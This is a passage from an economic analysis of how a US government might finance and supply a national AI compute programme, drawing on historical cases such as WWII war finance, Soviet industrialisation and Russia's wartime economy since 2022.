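Price controls make it less profitable to add supply, and they encourage companies to sell where the controls don't apply. From 1954, American regulators capped the price of natural gas sold across state lines, but not of gas sold within the state that produced it. When market prices rose in the 1970s, producers sold more of their new gas in-state. In the winter of 1976–77, shortages closed schools and factories in several northern states, while Texas had enough gas. If the government capped the price of compute in the United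 States, companies would have a similar reason to install their next chips abroad.

Companies can also cut investment years before a government takes their assets. In 1971 Venezuela passed a law that would transfer foreign oil companies' equipment to the state, without payment, when their concessions ended. Most concessions were due to end in 1983 or later. Output fell from about 3.7 million barrels a day in 1970 to about 2.3 million in 1975, the year before Venezuela nationalised the industry. Some of the fall was deliberate government policy to conserve oil, but the companies also had little reason to look for oil they would not own.

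An investor who wants a 15% return and sees a 10% chance each year that the state will take everything needs to earn about 28% in the years when it doesn't. The American Constitution requires the government to compensate owners, which greatly reduces this effect for chips and buildings. But AI investors are also paying for a chance at the prize, and a court might award them only the equipment's current market value. In the contest formula, spending is proportional to *V*, so if companies see a 50% chance that the state will take the prize from the winner, they spend half as much. The 5% public stake that Sam Altman reportedly suggested would reduce spending by only about 5%.

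Fear of seizure would probably reduce investment in power plants and chip factories more than investment in chips. An investor who recovers the cost of a chip in a year or two can ignore what the government might do after that, but a chip factory needs many years of sales to recover its cost. Private money would move toward equipment that pays back quickly, and the parts of the supply chain that already grow slowest would grow even more slowly. A government that wanted to keep the option of taking over the laboratories could limit this damage by saying in advance what compensation it would pay.

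Private investors also leave when the state takes the materials they need. In the spring of 1942 the War Production Board banned most construction not needed for the war, and American private investment fell by more than half between 1941 and 1943. A national AI project with first claim on turbines and memory chips would leave some private developers with empty buildings and debts. Public borrowing can also discourage private investment by raising the interest rates companies pay.

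### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Financing for AI became harder to find during 2026, and smaller companies had the most trouble. In February investors ordered nearly five dollars' worth of the big technology companies' bonds for every dollar on offer, but by July they ordered less than two, according to Fortune (2026). When CleanSpark, a bitcoin-mining company, borrowed $2.3 billion in September, it had to pay 7.875% interest and sell the bonds for 98.5 cents on the dollar, even though Meta was to be the tenant of the data centre it was building. Dong reports that all four sales of lower-rated data-centre bonds since July were at a discount, compared with three of the ten before them. In October the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell to levels that suggest a serious risk of default, according to Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom*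 (2026), which quotes Reuters.

On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, which left it nearly 12% below its record of 6 October. The largest companies on the exchange lost $2.5 trillion in value that day, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Investors were already worried about higher interest rates and the returns on AI spending, but the immediate cause was the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections two days earlier, which made investors fear that governments would pause the construction of data centres. In Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), analysts at the bank UBS estimate that such pauses could put at risk about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028.

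No government had paused anything nationally by then, so investors were reacting to what the state might do. Reuters reported that shares fell 12% at CoreWeave and more than 14% at several data-centre operators, but only 2 to 2.5% at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. Those three can pay for a great deal of construction from their own income, while CoreWeave and the data-centre operators need new loans, which no government has promised to guarantee.

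In August Epoch AI had concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI growth, and in September Dong found no major deal that had been withdrawn. The sell-off doesn't refute Epoch AI's conclusion for the largest companies. But developers with weak credit are building many of the sites those companies plan to rent, so financial trouble among the developers could still delay the companies.

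If the sell-off became a full bust, a national project would be cheaper to start. A government could buy chips and half-built data centres from bankrupt owners. At half price, an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion would buy twice as much. The government could also lend to the owners in return for shares, or promise to rent their unused compute. Any of these measures would limit the fire sales in the BIS model, but would also lead investors to expect a rescue next time.

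A government might step in mainly to stop a rival from buying the equipment. The telecoms company Global Crossing owned an undersea cable network and listed $22 billion in assets when it went bankrupt in January 2002. Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong company, tried to buy a stake in Global Crossing but withdrew in 2003 because of American security concerns. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% for $250 million.

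Buying distressed data centres would not help the companies that make their parts. A bust would confirm the memory manufacturers' fear of having too much capacity. A government that waited for low prices could get plenty of existing chips, but the next generation could then be years late. To prevent that delay, the government would have to order from the manufacturers while private customers were cancelling their orders.

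## How a state would pay

A government can always tax, borrow or create the dollars for such orders, but it cannot produce electricians, transformers or memory chips the same way. If total output does not rise, each extra percentage point of GDP spent on AI has to come out of consumption, other investment or other public spending, or from imports that foreigners supply on credit.

Taking 5% of GDP from either consumption or private investment alone would be a heavy cut. Consumption is about 68% of American GDP, so households would have to consume about 7% less to free up the whole amount. Private investment is about 18% of GDP, and it would fall by more than a quarter. Foreign credit helps only with what can be imported, which includes chips from Taiwan but few of the electricians needed to wire a data centre in Texas.

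Idle workers and factories loosen the constraint, as they did in the United States after 1940. Conigrave and Shin, economists at the OECD, argue that in today's rearmament, borrowing to buy weapons can raise output where industry has spare capacity, as in parts of German manufacturing. Elsewhere, they say, arms makers hire engineers and software developers away from other employers, and prices and interest rates rise.

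### What each way of paying does

The Congressional Research Service's *Financing Issues and Economic Effects of American Wars* lists four ways to pay for a war: higher taxes, cuts in other spending, borrowing from the public and creating money. Higher taxes and spending cuts remove demand while the war adds it. Borrowing and money creation remove less, so they tend to cause a boom that the economy cannot sustain.

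If the state pays with a tax, Congress decides who gives up income. If it sells bonds, lenders choose to postpone their spending. If too few people are willing to lend, interest rates rise until other borrowers, such as housebuilders, decide not to borrow. If the state pays with new money, prices rise, and people with cash or fixed incomes can buy less.

A government can also force people to save. In 1940 the economist John Maynard Keynes proposed that Britain withhold part of people's wages and return the money after the war. Britain adopted a smaller version but didn't finish repaying the money until the 1970s, when it bought far less. The central bank can instead cap interest rates by promising to buy government bonds at a fixed price. The government then borrows cheaply, and savers may earn less than inflation.

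Most governments would probably start by borrowing. The World Economic Forum's *Countries want to spend a lot more on defence* describes a 2025 survey of chief economists about rearmament, in which 86% expected governments to borrow more and only 25% thought tax increases likely.

### How the United States paid for the Second World War

Between fiscal years 1942 and 1945, the US federal government spent about $298 billion and collected about $128 billion in taxes, or 43% of its spending. Borrowing and newly created money covered the rest. Revenue still tripled as a share of GDP, from 6.7% in 1940 to 20.5% in 1944.

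Much of the new revenue came from people who had never paid income tax. About 4 million Americans paid it in 1939 and about 43 million in 1945. Congress halved the income a single person could earn tax-free, from $1,000 to $500, and from July 1943 it made employers deduct the tax from wages. By 1944 the lowest rate was 23% and the highest 94%. The tax raised $0.9 billion in 1940 and $19.7 billion in 1944.

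The excess-profits tax applied to earnings above a company's prewar average, or above a set return on its capital. The top rate rose from 50% in 1940 to 95% in 1944, though Congress promised to return a tenth of the money after the war. Together with the ordinary corporate tax, it provided more than a third of federal revenue in 1945. Such a tax today would recover some of what chipmakers gain from a shortage. But a 95% rate would leave them little reason to control costs or pay for a new factory themselves.

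The Treasury also held eight bond drives, which raised about $157 billion, mostly from insurers, companies and other institutions. The best-known bond for households, Series E, cost $18.75 and paid $25 after ten years, a return of 2.9% a year.

Government bonds absorbed less of American households' spending power during the Second World War than inflation or personal taxes did. *Fiscal and monetary policy during World War II* (Marginal Revolution, 2009) quotes the historian Harold Vatter's estimate that Americans had $290 billion of excess income in wartime, roughly the amount by which their pre-tax incomes exceeded what there was to buy. Inflation absorbed 29% of it, cash and bank deposits 24%, personal taxes 23% and government securities 17%. Many people saved because rationing and the lack of new cars left them little choice.

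### The cap on interest rates

Total US federal debt rose from $41 billion in September 1939 to $278 billion in December 1945. In *Three world wars*, Hall and Sargent (2022) calculate that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, bought just 7% of the new debt. Its promise to buy mattered more than its purchases. From 1942 it held yields at 0.375% on short-term Treasury bills and at no more than 2.5% on long-term bonds. *Fiscal Dominance and US Monetary Policy*, a paper from the Cleveland Fed, explains that this convinced investors they would gain nothing by waiting for higher yields.

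For more than a year the promise was almost enough on its own, and the Federal Reserve made no large purchases of bills until 1943, according to the Chicago Fed. But the cap made long-term bonds nearly as safe as bills, and the bonds yielded over six times as much. Investors switched from bills to bonds, and the Federal Reserve had to buy the bills they didn't want. By late 1945 it held 75% of all bills outstanding, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. It paid for them with new money, so it could not tighten credit to fight inflation while the cap lasted.

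Price controls held down inflation during the war, but most ended in 1946. By 1948 consumer prices were 34% higher than in 1945. The Federal Reserve wanted to let interest rates rise, but President Truman resisted. He had seen the market price of his own bonds fall after the First World War and wanted to protect the new bondholders. The cap on rates lasted until the Treasury and the Federal Reserve reached an agreement in March 1951.

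Bondholders still lost purchasing power. A family that paid $18.75 for a Series E bond in 1942 received $25 in 1952, but that $25 bought only what about $15.40 had bought in 1942, 18% less than the family had paid. Hall and Sargent find that federal bonds as a whole lost purchasing power over the 12 years after the war began.

Taxpayers paid much of the rest. Military spending fell after the war but taxes stayed well above their prewar level, so for many years the government ran surpluses before interest payments. Publicly held debt fell from 106% of GDP in 1946 to less than 25% in the mid-1970s, a decline that the Peterson Foundation's *Deficits and Debt in the Lens of History* attributes to several causes. Economic growth and inflation also contributed.

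A government would find it harder to impose such losses on its lenders now. Hall and Sargent think changes in the bond market have made inflation a weaker tool. Since 2008 the Federal Reserve has also paid interest on the deposits banks hold with it. When the Fed creates those deposits to buy government bonds, it replaces one interest-bearing debt with another, so the state saves little if short-term rates rise.

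### An extra 5% of GDP today

The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget estimates for Congress, puts the U.S. deficit for fiscal 2026 at 6.2% of GDP and revenue at $5.4 trillion (reported in Pringle 2026, *After a summer of reorganizing public debt*). Interest cost $1.14 trillion. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) puts revenue at 16.7% of GDP and publicly held debt at $32.3 trillion, or 100% of GDP. In 1940 that debt was about 44% of GDP.

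An extra 5% of GDP would be about $1.6 trillion a year, more than six Apollo-sized budgets and about twice what the five big technology companies plan to spend in 2026. The table compares three ways to raise that amount every year from 2027 to 2036. The comparison starts from the Congressional Budget Office's (2026) February baseline, in which debt reaches 120% of GDP in 2036.

| | Taxes | Bonds | Private loans with a full federal guarantee |
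|---|---|---|---|
| Federal revenue | Up 30% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Deficit, from the 2026 level | 6.2% of GDP | 11.2% | About 6.7% |
| Debt in 2036 | 120% of GDP | About 170% | About 125%, or 145% if all the loans fail |
| Who gives up resources at first | Taxpayers | Mainly other borrowers | Mainly other borrowers |
| Who pays if AI disappoints | Taxpayers, who have already paid | Later taxpayers or bondholders | Shareholders, then later taxpayers |

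**Taxes.** Funding the whole project through taxes would raise federal revenue by five percentage points of GDP, to 21.7%, a larger share than the federal government has ever collected. Individual income tax provides about half of federal revenue, so receipts from it would have to rise by about 60% if it covered the whole increase. Congress imposed an increase about three times as large, as a share of GDP, between 1940 and 1944.

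**Bonds.** The CBO's projections imply that interest will add about 4% a year to the debt and that GDP in dollars will grow at about the same rate. Each year's borrowing, with interest, would therefore stay at about 5% of GDP, and ten years of it would add about 50 percentage points to the ratio of debt to GDP. By the CBO's rule of thumb, interest rates rise by 0.02 percentage points for each extra point of debt, so the borrowing would raise them by a full point. On a debt of 170% of GDP, that would eventually cost 1.7% of GDP a year, about a third as much as the project itself.

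**Guarantees.** Federal budget rules count a loan guarantee at its expected cost. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI revenue falls short and lenders recover only half their money. The expected loss is 10%, so guaranteeing $1.6 trillion of loans a year adds only $160 billion to the annual deficit. But loans to AI companies would tend to fail together, and if they did, the government would lose $800 billion on each year's lending. The project would also use as many workers and turbines as a tax-funded one.

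The February baseline may already be too optimistic. On 8 October the ten-year Treasury yield was more than a percentage point above the CBO's projection, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026). Even without an AI project, the CBO estimates that rates 1.5 points above its projections through 2036 would add $6 trillion to deficits and raise debt to 133% of GDP. Long-term yields have since fallen, partly because of the sell-off in AI shares.

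### Debt that outlives the chips

AI chips may be obsolete after four years. If a government sold 30-year bonds to buy them, taxpayers would pay interest for 26 years after the chips had lost most of their value. The Hoover Dam, by contrast, has produced electricity since 1936, long enough to pay off several rounds of bonds.

Because computing equipment has a short life, it would also be a permanent expense. About two thirds of the $1.6 trillion a year, or $1.1 trillion, would go on this equipment, and from the fifth year all of that money would replace older equipment. If Berg and Ho's 30% yearly improvement continued, the replacements would offer nearly three times as much computing power per dollar, so total computing power would still grow. But if the government stopped buying, most of its equipment would be obsolete four years later.

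Borrowing could still make sense. The ammunition of the Second World War lost its value once it was fired, and the government repaid that debt by taxing the whole economy. Chips may also earn back their price before they become obsolete, as current rental prices suggest. But a project that used its chips for military research would earn no rent from them, so the government would depend on taxes to repay the debt, as it did for the war.

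### Taxing an automated economy

Most federal revenue comes from taxes on wages, through income and payroll taxes. Budget experts therefore worry that AI could shrink the tax base by replacing workers (Pringle, 2026, *Over the next decade, the U.S. Treasury will spend $20 trillion*). Much of the income would instead go to the owners of chips, robots and land, whom the government taxes less.

Suppose workers receive 60% of national income and pay 20% of their share in federal tax, while owners of capital receive 40% and pay 12%. Revenue is then 16.8% of national income, close to the actual figure. If automation cuts the workers' share to 30%, revenue falls to 14.4%, and the economy would have to be 17% larger to bring in the same amount. If full automation eliminated wages, revenue would be 12% unless Congress raised the tax on capital.

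Congress could raise the money through taxes, but it would have to choose carefully what to tax. Because servers are fully deductible in the first year, a company that spends all its profits on new ones may owe almost no corporate tax. Ending that deduction would raise revenue sooner but make the project's own equipment more expensive. A tax on the profits that owners withdraw, or on what they consume, would slow investment less, but it would bring in little while owners were reinvesting nearly everything, which is when a mobilised government would most need the money.

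### Growing out of the debt

Some politicians hope AI will make the economy grow fast enough to solve the debt problem. Debt is now about equal to a year's GDP, so a deficit of 6.2% of GDP makes the debt grow by about 6.2% a year. To keep the ratio of debt to GDP steady, GDP has to grow at the same rate before adjusting for inflation. Paying for the project with bonds would raise that rate to 11.2%, or about 9% after 2% inflation. The Congressional Budget Office's *By the Numbers* (2026) projects 1.8% growth after inflation, which already includes faster productivity growth from AI.

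A temporary project would need much less. Five years of borrowing would add an amount equal to 25% of GDP to the debt. At 4% interest, the government would owe 1% of GDP a year in interest. If it collects 16.7% of any additional income, a permanent 6% rise in GDP would cover that interest, provided Congress spends none of the new revenue on anything else. At 6% interest, GDP would have to rise by 9%. If all the additional income is capital income, which is taxed at 12% in the earlier example, GDP would have to rise by more than 8% even at 4% interest.

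In Wachter and Wachter's central case, GDP rises by 5%, which would not quite cover the interest on the debt. Private companies are also already spending so much that they would need that extra output themselves. In the most optimistic case, GDP rises by 58%, and the debt would be easy to service. Phil Swagel, the director of the Congressional Budget Office, told a panel in October that stronger growth would help but "it's not enough".

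Growth may also come too late. If it took ten years, the government would have to keep replacing its chips and would by then have borrowed 50% of GDP. At an interest rate of 4%, the economy would have to be 12% larger for the government to cover the interest.

Interest rates could also rise before growth does. Chow and colleagues' formula gives a real interest rate of nearly 8% for a one-in-five chance of 30% growth. If the government paid that rate on all its debt, interest would take almost half of its current revenue. If growth then reached 30%, the rate would be 31%, so growth alone would not shrink new debt relative to the economy. The government would have to repay that debt from tax revenue, which would double in less than three years if it grew with the economy.

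However, fast growth would shrink debt that the government had already sold at low fixed rates, at the expense of the people who held it. A government that expected an intelligence explosion would want to sell 30-year bonds now, before investors expected one too. In the summer of 2026 the Treasury did the opposite, buying back long-term bonds and selling short-term debt that it will soon have to refinance.

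## What past mobilisations did to output, productivity and living standards

American GDP was 77% higher in 1944 than in 1940. Almost all of the extra output went to the war. A bomber adds its price to GDP, as a house does, even if the bomber crashes a week later. GDP can therefore grow quickly while people consume less and factories become less efficient, and the growth may stop when the state stops buying.

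### The United States from 1940 to 1950

The table combines growth rates from DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)* with the official index in FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*. The last column is an estimate by the economic historian Robert Higgs, who corrected consumer spending for inflation that the official price figures missed.

| Year | Real GDP growth | Real GDP (1940 = 100) | Consumption per person (1940 = 100) |
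|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 8.8% | 100 | 100 |
| 1941 | 17.7% | 118 | 104 |
| 1942 | 18.9% | 140 | 100 |
| 1943 | 17.0% | 164 | 98 |
| 1944 | 7.9% | 177 | 98 |
| 1945 | −1.0% | 175 | 102 |
| 1946 | −11.6% | 155 | 121 |
| 1947 | −1.1% | 153 | 124 |
| 1948 | 4.1% | 159 | 123 |
| 1949 | −0.6% | 158 | 125 |
| 1950 | 8.7% | 172 | – |

Output and consumption often moved in opposite directions. In 1942 and 1943 US GDP grew by more than a sixth each year while consumption per person fell. In 1946 GDP fell by almost 12%, the second-largest annual fall in the official series, while consumption per person rose by 18%. GDP in 1950 was still about 3% below its wartime peak, although Americans were living much better than in 1944.

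Much of the wartime growth came from more people working longer hours. Civilian unemployment fell from 9.5% in 1940 to below 2% from 1943, according to a commentary on the economics site VoxEU, and the average week in manufacturing lengthened from 38 hours to 45. The number of people at work or in uniform rose by roughly a third. If everyone's hours had grown as much as factory workers' did, total hours worked would have risen by a little under 60%. The remaining growth in GDP must have come from new plant, higher productivity or the way officials valued weapons.

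Rockoff (1995), in *From Plowshares to Swords*, concludes that idle resources, including unemployed workers, were important before the United States entered the Second World War and relatively unimportant afterwards. By then the government was drawing in women, teenagers and retired people, and moving workers out of civilian industries.

New factories and equipment mattered throughout the US mobilisation for the Second World War. *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model for Coping with Climate* (Rockoff, 2016) cites an estimate that public and private investors spent about $29 billion on them during the war. Steel output reached 1.8 times its 1939 level, while aluminium output rose almost sevenfold and magnesium output 72-fold.

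### Whether Americans lived better during the war

Higgs argued in 1992 that wartime prosperity was a myth. Official figures show almost no change in consumption per person between 1941 and 1944, but they rely too heavily on controlled prices. Confectioners shrank their chocolate bars, and landlords with controlled rents put off repairs. Rockoff describes "forced uptrading", in which manufacturers stopped making their cheapest lines, so poorer families had to buy more expensive ones. If true prices rose faster than official ones, people's money bought less than the figures suggest. Higgs estimated that consumption per person fell by 6% between 1941 and 1943 and had not fully recovered by 1945. People also worked longer hours, and factory injuries became more common.

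The economist J. W. Mason disputes this picture of austerity in *Guns and Ice Cream*, pointing out that in official figures, consumption per civilian was 5% higher in 1944 than in 1940. Some physical quantities support those figures. Civilians ate 154 pounds of meat each in 1944, compared with 142 in 1940, and bought about 5% more shoes a year than in 1941. The government still had to ration both because total civilian wages and salaries had risen by 170%, and at fixed prices people wanted to buy far more than the shops had. The richest tenth's share of income also fell from 45% to 33%, so most households probably did better than the average.

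The choice of starting year accounts for part of the disagreement. In the official figures, consumption per person rose by about 5% in 1941 and then stayed level, so most of the gain since 1940 came before Pearl Harbor. The price index accounts for much of the rest. Between 1940 and 1944, consumption per person fell by 2% on Higgs's figures and rose by 5% on the official ones. Both changes are small beside a 77% rise in GDP. Rockoff agrees with Higgs that the statistics are misleading, but thinks Americans got through the war without serious damage to their living standards.

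Households gave up more than the consumption figures show, because they could not buy new cars and few could buy new houses. Mason acknowledges that civilian investment in 1943 and 1944 was only about a third of its prewar level. A country can run down its houses, cars and civilian machinery for three or four years without much visible loss, but doing so for ten would be much harder.

### What an extra dollar of public spending adds

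Mason also argues that the war hardly reduced civilian output. Between 1939 and 1944, annual military output rose by an amount equal to 80% of prewar GDP, while annual civilian output fell by less than 4% of prewar GDP. But civilian output might have grown without the war. GDP had risen by 8% in 1939 and almost 9% in 1940, when American rearmament had barely begun.

Economists try to estimate how public spending affects private activity with the spending multiplier, which is the change in GDP divided by the change in public spending that caused it. With a multiplier of 1, an extra $100 of public spending raises GDP by $100 and leaves private activity unchanged. With a multiplier of 0.6, GDP rises by only $60, so private activity has fallen by $40. A multiplier above 1 means the spending has also increased private activity.

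Estimates for the Second World War suggest that the spending multiplier fell as the economy ran out of spare capacity. VoxEU reports a multiplier of 1.8 when many workers and factories were idle, and 0.88 once manufacturing reached capacity in the second half of 1941. Estimates for the whole war are about 0.6 and 0.3. At 0.3, each dollar of war spending displaced about 70 cents of other output. These figures may be too low for peacetime because the wartime government also banned production of many civilian goods and drafted millions of workers.

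Military spending is useful for estimating multipliers because governments usually rearm in response to foreign threats, not conditions in their own economy. *Guns and Growth* (Ilzetzki 2025), a Kiel Institute report, reviews this research. Studies of American military spending since the Second World War find a national multiplier of about 1. Including the world wars lowers the estimate to about two thirds. Comparisons between American states give about 1.5, but all states have the same interest rates and pay the same federal taxes. The national multiplier might therefore be about 1.5 if the central bank did not raise interest rates and the government borrowed most of the money.

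Ilzetzki estimates that European GDP would rise by 0.9% to 1.5% if governments raised defence spending from 2% to 3.5% of GDP, which implies a multiplier of 0.6 to 1. This is a one-time rise in the level of GDP. Spread over five years, it would add only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, and nothing after that.

The result also depends on how governments pay and where they buy. Ilzetzki warns that GDP would rise less, and might fall, if governments raised taxes instead of borrowing. Europe buys nearly 80% of its military equipment from outside the European Union, and those orders create work elsewhere, as American orders for Taiwanese chips do.

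Ilzetzki finds only mixed evidence that multipliers are higher when unemployment is high. Some studies find a clear difference, but others that use American military spending find none. Unemployment was about 5% at the start of both the Korean and Vietnam wars, which was high for the time, and inflation still rose. During the Korean War, public spending rose from 16% to 24% of GDP in 18 months. Households remembered the shortages of the Second World War and rushed to buy durable goods, so prices jumped before many goods were scarce. Companies that expected a national AI project to get priority for chips and turbines could set off a similar rush by ordering early.

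### Why productivity fell in manufacturing and rose in aircraft plants

Alexander Field, an economic historian at Santa Clara University, finds in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025) that the war left American industry less efficient. He compares manufacturing in 1941 and 1948, when most output was civilian, because wartime prices are hard to interpret. Many other economists have concluded that the war made industry permanently more efficient, and factories did produce weapons at a falling cost per unit.

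Field measures productivity as the growth in output that the growth of capital and labour does not explain:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labour growth

The weights are roughly the shares of income that go to owners of capital and to workers. An earlier draft, *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field, 2018), reports that manufacturing output grew by 1.98% a year between 1941 and 1948, labour by 1.94% and privately owned capital by 3.90%. With these figures, the formula gives productivity growth of −0.55% a year. The later work adds government-owned plants, which raises capital growth to 6.75% a year and lowers productivity growth to −1.40%. At that rate, manufacturing productivity was about 9% lower in 1948 than in 1941, after growing by about 3% a year between 1929 and 1941.

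The larger decline therefore depends on how useful the government's plants were after the war. Higgs (2004), in *Wartime Socialization of Investment*, argues that most of the government's investment had little or no value beyond helping to win the war. If so, counting it at full value overstates the capital that factories could use in 1948, and productivity fell by less than 1.40% a year. But Mason notes that in 1947 plants the government had built for the war still made about half of American aluminium and all synthetic rubber. Even if none of the government's plants count, Field's earlier figure shows a small decline.

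Field's explanation is that manufacturers had to switch abruptly to products they had never made and then switch back, with shortages, hoarding and stoppages in between. They learned a great deal about making particular weapons, but stopped making most of them in 1945 or earlier.

Field's estimate for the war years is even lower, with manufacturing productivity falling 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 (*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, 2023). That figure is much less certain because nobody knows how to value new weapons. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24 but flew farther and carried more. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, a factory that switched to B-29s and made a third as many planes had the same output. If it was worth two, output fell by a third. Government statisticians had no way to decide, so they assumed during the war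 that weapons prices were flat.

Ethan Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2023) avoids this problem by studying individual models of aircraft. It uses monthly reports from 61 plants that built 83 models on 204 production lines. The reports show how many hours of work went into the last plane each plant delivered that month, and other records show how much floor space and how many shifts the plant used.

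A simple comparison would be misleading because the military sent orders to the plants it expected to deliver quickly. Ilzetzki therefore needed changes in demand that were unrelated to a plant's own performance. For a line that made bombers, he used the number of bombers that all other lines in the country produced that month. That number rose when commanders wanted more bombers and fewer fighters, regardless of which plants were improving.

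An extra 1% of demand raised a production line's productivity by about a third of a percent over the following year. Plants that initially used their capital intensively gained up to twice as much as plants with spare capacity. Ilzetzki calls this learning by necessity, because plants without spare capacity had to find better methods to meet new orders. Plants replaced near-handmade construction with assembly lines, sent work to outside suppliers and tried to reduce absenteeism, in some cases by paying for childcare or buses.

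The two findings are compatible, because a plant could get much better at building one bomber while manufacturing as a whole became less productive because of the switch to war production. Ilzetzki compares production lines in the same month, so a metal shortage that slowed every plant equally would not show up in this comparison, but it would lower productivity in Field's totals. Ilzetzki also follows each model separately, so the measured gains leave out the losses from closing a car line and opening an aircraft line.

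Ilzetzki and Field disagree more about how much of the learning lasted. Ilzetzki finds that plants which had built many aircraft at high utilisation took out more patents in the decade after the war. In the Kiel report he suggests that a temporary rise in military spending of 1% of GDP could raise long-run productivity by a quarter of a percent. Field thinks nearly all the lessons were specific to particular products. The aircraft industry did modernise, but it took most of its new methods from carmakers, who had used them for decades and learned little from the war themselves.

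Ilzetzki's report cites research on microchip factories which found that each 1% increase in experience reduced costs by 0.2%. Other manufacturers, including foreign ones, gained about a third as much. But very little of the learning carried over to the next generation of chips, even within the same company. A crash programme could therefore lower the cost of current chips but do little to reduce the cost of the next generation.

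### What lasted after the spending stopped

Cullen and Fishback (2006), in *Did Big Government's Largesse Help the Locals?*, found that war spending per person had almost no effect on the growth of retail sales per person in American counties by 1948, 1954 or 1958. People moved to the places with war plants and many stayed, so those places gained population but did not become much richer. The study only compares counties with each other, so it would miss any benefit from war production that spread evenly over the whole country.

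Research had more lasting effects than weapons production. The American Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities during the war, for work on subjects including radar, medicines and electronics. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced the resulting patents in *America, Jump-Started* (2023). Counties that had received more research money in a field kept producing more patents in it until at least the 1970s, and they gained more high-technology companies and jobs. Patents are an imperfect measure of economic growth, and some of these gains may have come at the expense of other counties.

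The space programme is a useful comparison because it combined research with large-scale manufacturing in peacetime. *Moonshot*, by Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley, compares places by whether their industries could supply technology that the Soviet Union was also pursuing. NASA's spending raised manufacturing output, employment and investment in space-related industries. But the effects were about as large as those of ordinary government spending, so the research brought no obvious extra benefit to local manufacturers.

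National data over a longer period are more encouraging. London Business School's *Defence spending fuels innovation* describes a study of 125 years of American public spending by Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico. They found that military build-ups raise output for many years, mainly because they shift public spending towards research. Peacetime research programmes had similar effects, while the effects of ordinary public investment in equipment and structures were shorter-lived. Economics Observatory reports that the multiplier in their study passes 1 after about six years and reaches 2 after 15. Because the study covers the whole economy, it can include benefits that a comparison of counties would miss, such as those from a technology that every region adopts. But other causes of growth are harder to rule out over 15 years.

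This evidence suggests that what an AI budget buys matters at least as much as its size. Most of the money in the crash programmes considered so far would buy chips and buildings, which resemble the equipment spending with shorter-lived effects. Research may also attract private money. According to Economics Observatory, a 10% rise in public defence research is associated with a 5% rise in private research spending. However, public research in health, science and education usually brings higher returns than defence research, so an AI project that took scientists or funding from those fields could slow growth.

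### The Soviet Union in the 1930s

Stalin's five-year plans are the best-known peacetime attempt to force up a country's investment share. Between 1928 and 1940 the Soviet state roughly doubled the share of output that went into investment, mostly in heavy industry, and GDP grew by about 5% a year. The urban population rose from 26 million in 1926 to 56 million in 1939 as people left farms for factories and building sites.

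The state obtained much of the food for these workers by forcing peasants into collective farms and seizing grain, some of which it exported to pay for foreign machinery. Peasants slaughtered much of their livestock rather than hand it over. The famine of 1932–33 killed between five and eight million people.

Historians still disagree about whether the policy achieved its own aims. Robert Allen, in *Farm to Factory* (2003), argues that the investment drive worked because Soviet planners gave jobs to rural people who had added little to farm output, and because the new steel and machinery industries made further investment possible. On Allen's figures, consumption per person was higher by the late 1930s than in 1928. But he finds that collectivisation added little to growth, so the state could have industrialised almost as fast without it.

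Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov, Sergei Guriev and Aleh Tsyvinski reach a harsher conclusion in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (2013). They used a model of an economy with farms and factories to compare Stalin's policies with a continuation of trends from before the First World War. The policies reduced people's welfare by the equivalent of 24% of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, and raised it by 16% after 1941. Someone born in 1928 had a net lifetime loss of 1%, not counting the harm from political repression. Productivity generally stayed below its pre-1914 trend.

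The conclusions differ partly because each study compares Soviet growth with a different alternative. Allen doubts that a capitalist Russia would have grown quickly after 1917, whereas Cheremukhin and his co-authors assume that tsarist growth would have continued. No data can settle what would have happened. Both accounts, though, describe a country with tens of millions of farm workers whom the state could move into industry. The United States in 2026 has no such reserve, and China's is much smaller than it was a generation ago.

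### Russia since 2022

Russia's war economy is an example of a state increasing its demands on a country already short of workers. Russian GDP fell by a little over 1% in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine and the first large sanctions. It then grew by about 4% or more in both 2023 and 2024 as the government roughly doubled defence spending, to about 7% of GDP. Arms factories added shifts, and wages in their regions rose quickly.

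By 2024 unemployment in Russia was below 3%. The army had taken hundreds of thousands of men and hundreds of thousands of other people had emigrated, so employers that wanted to expand had to hire mainly from one another. Consumer prices rose by 9.5% that year. In October 2024 the central bank raised its main interest rate to 21%, which made borrowing very expensive for civilian companies, while many arms makers had access to subsidised loans. Growth slowed to about 1% in 2025. Inflation also fell, and the central bank had cut its rate to 16% by the end of the year.

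Sanctions, emigration and casualties make Russia a poor guide to the size of the effects elsewhere, but the order of events is more informative. The economy grew fast for about two years by using up spare labour and capacity. After that, the mobilisation mostly raised wages and prices and reduced civilian investment.

### An AI programme while workers are still scarce

The American economy has less slack now than in 1940, so the lower multipliers are probably the better guide. Suppose the government spends an extra 5% of GDP a year on AI, all of it at home. With a multiplier of 0.6, GDP rises by 3% and other spending has to fall by 2% of GDP. If households bear the whole cut, they consume about 3% less. With a multiplier of 0.3, GDP rises by 1.5% and households consume about 5% less. If half the money buys imported chips, GDP rises by roughly half as much in each case, though foreign factories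 provide some of the resources.

Much of this gain would disappear if the spending stopped, as it did in 1946. If Ilzetzki's rule for military spending also applies to an increase of this size, a temporary programme of 5% of GDP would still raise long-run productivity by about 1.25%, which equals about eight months of growth at the 1.8% a year that the Congressional Budget Office expects. Field would expect a smaller gain. A programme with more research might raise productivity further.

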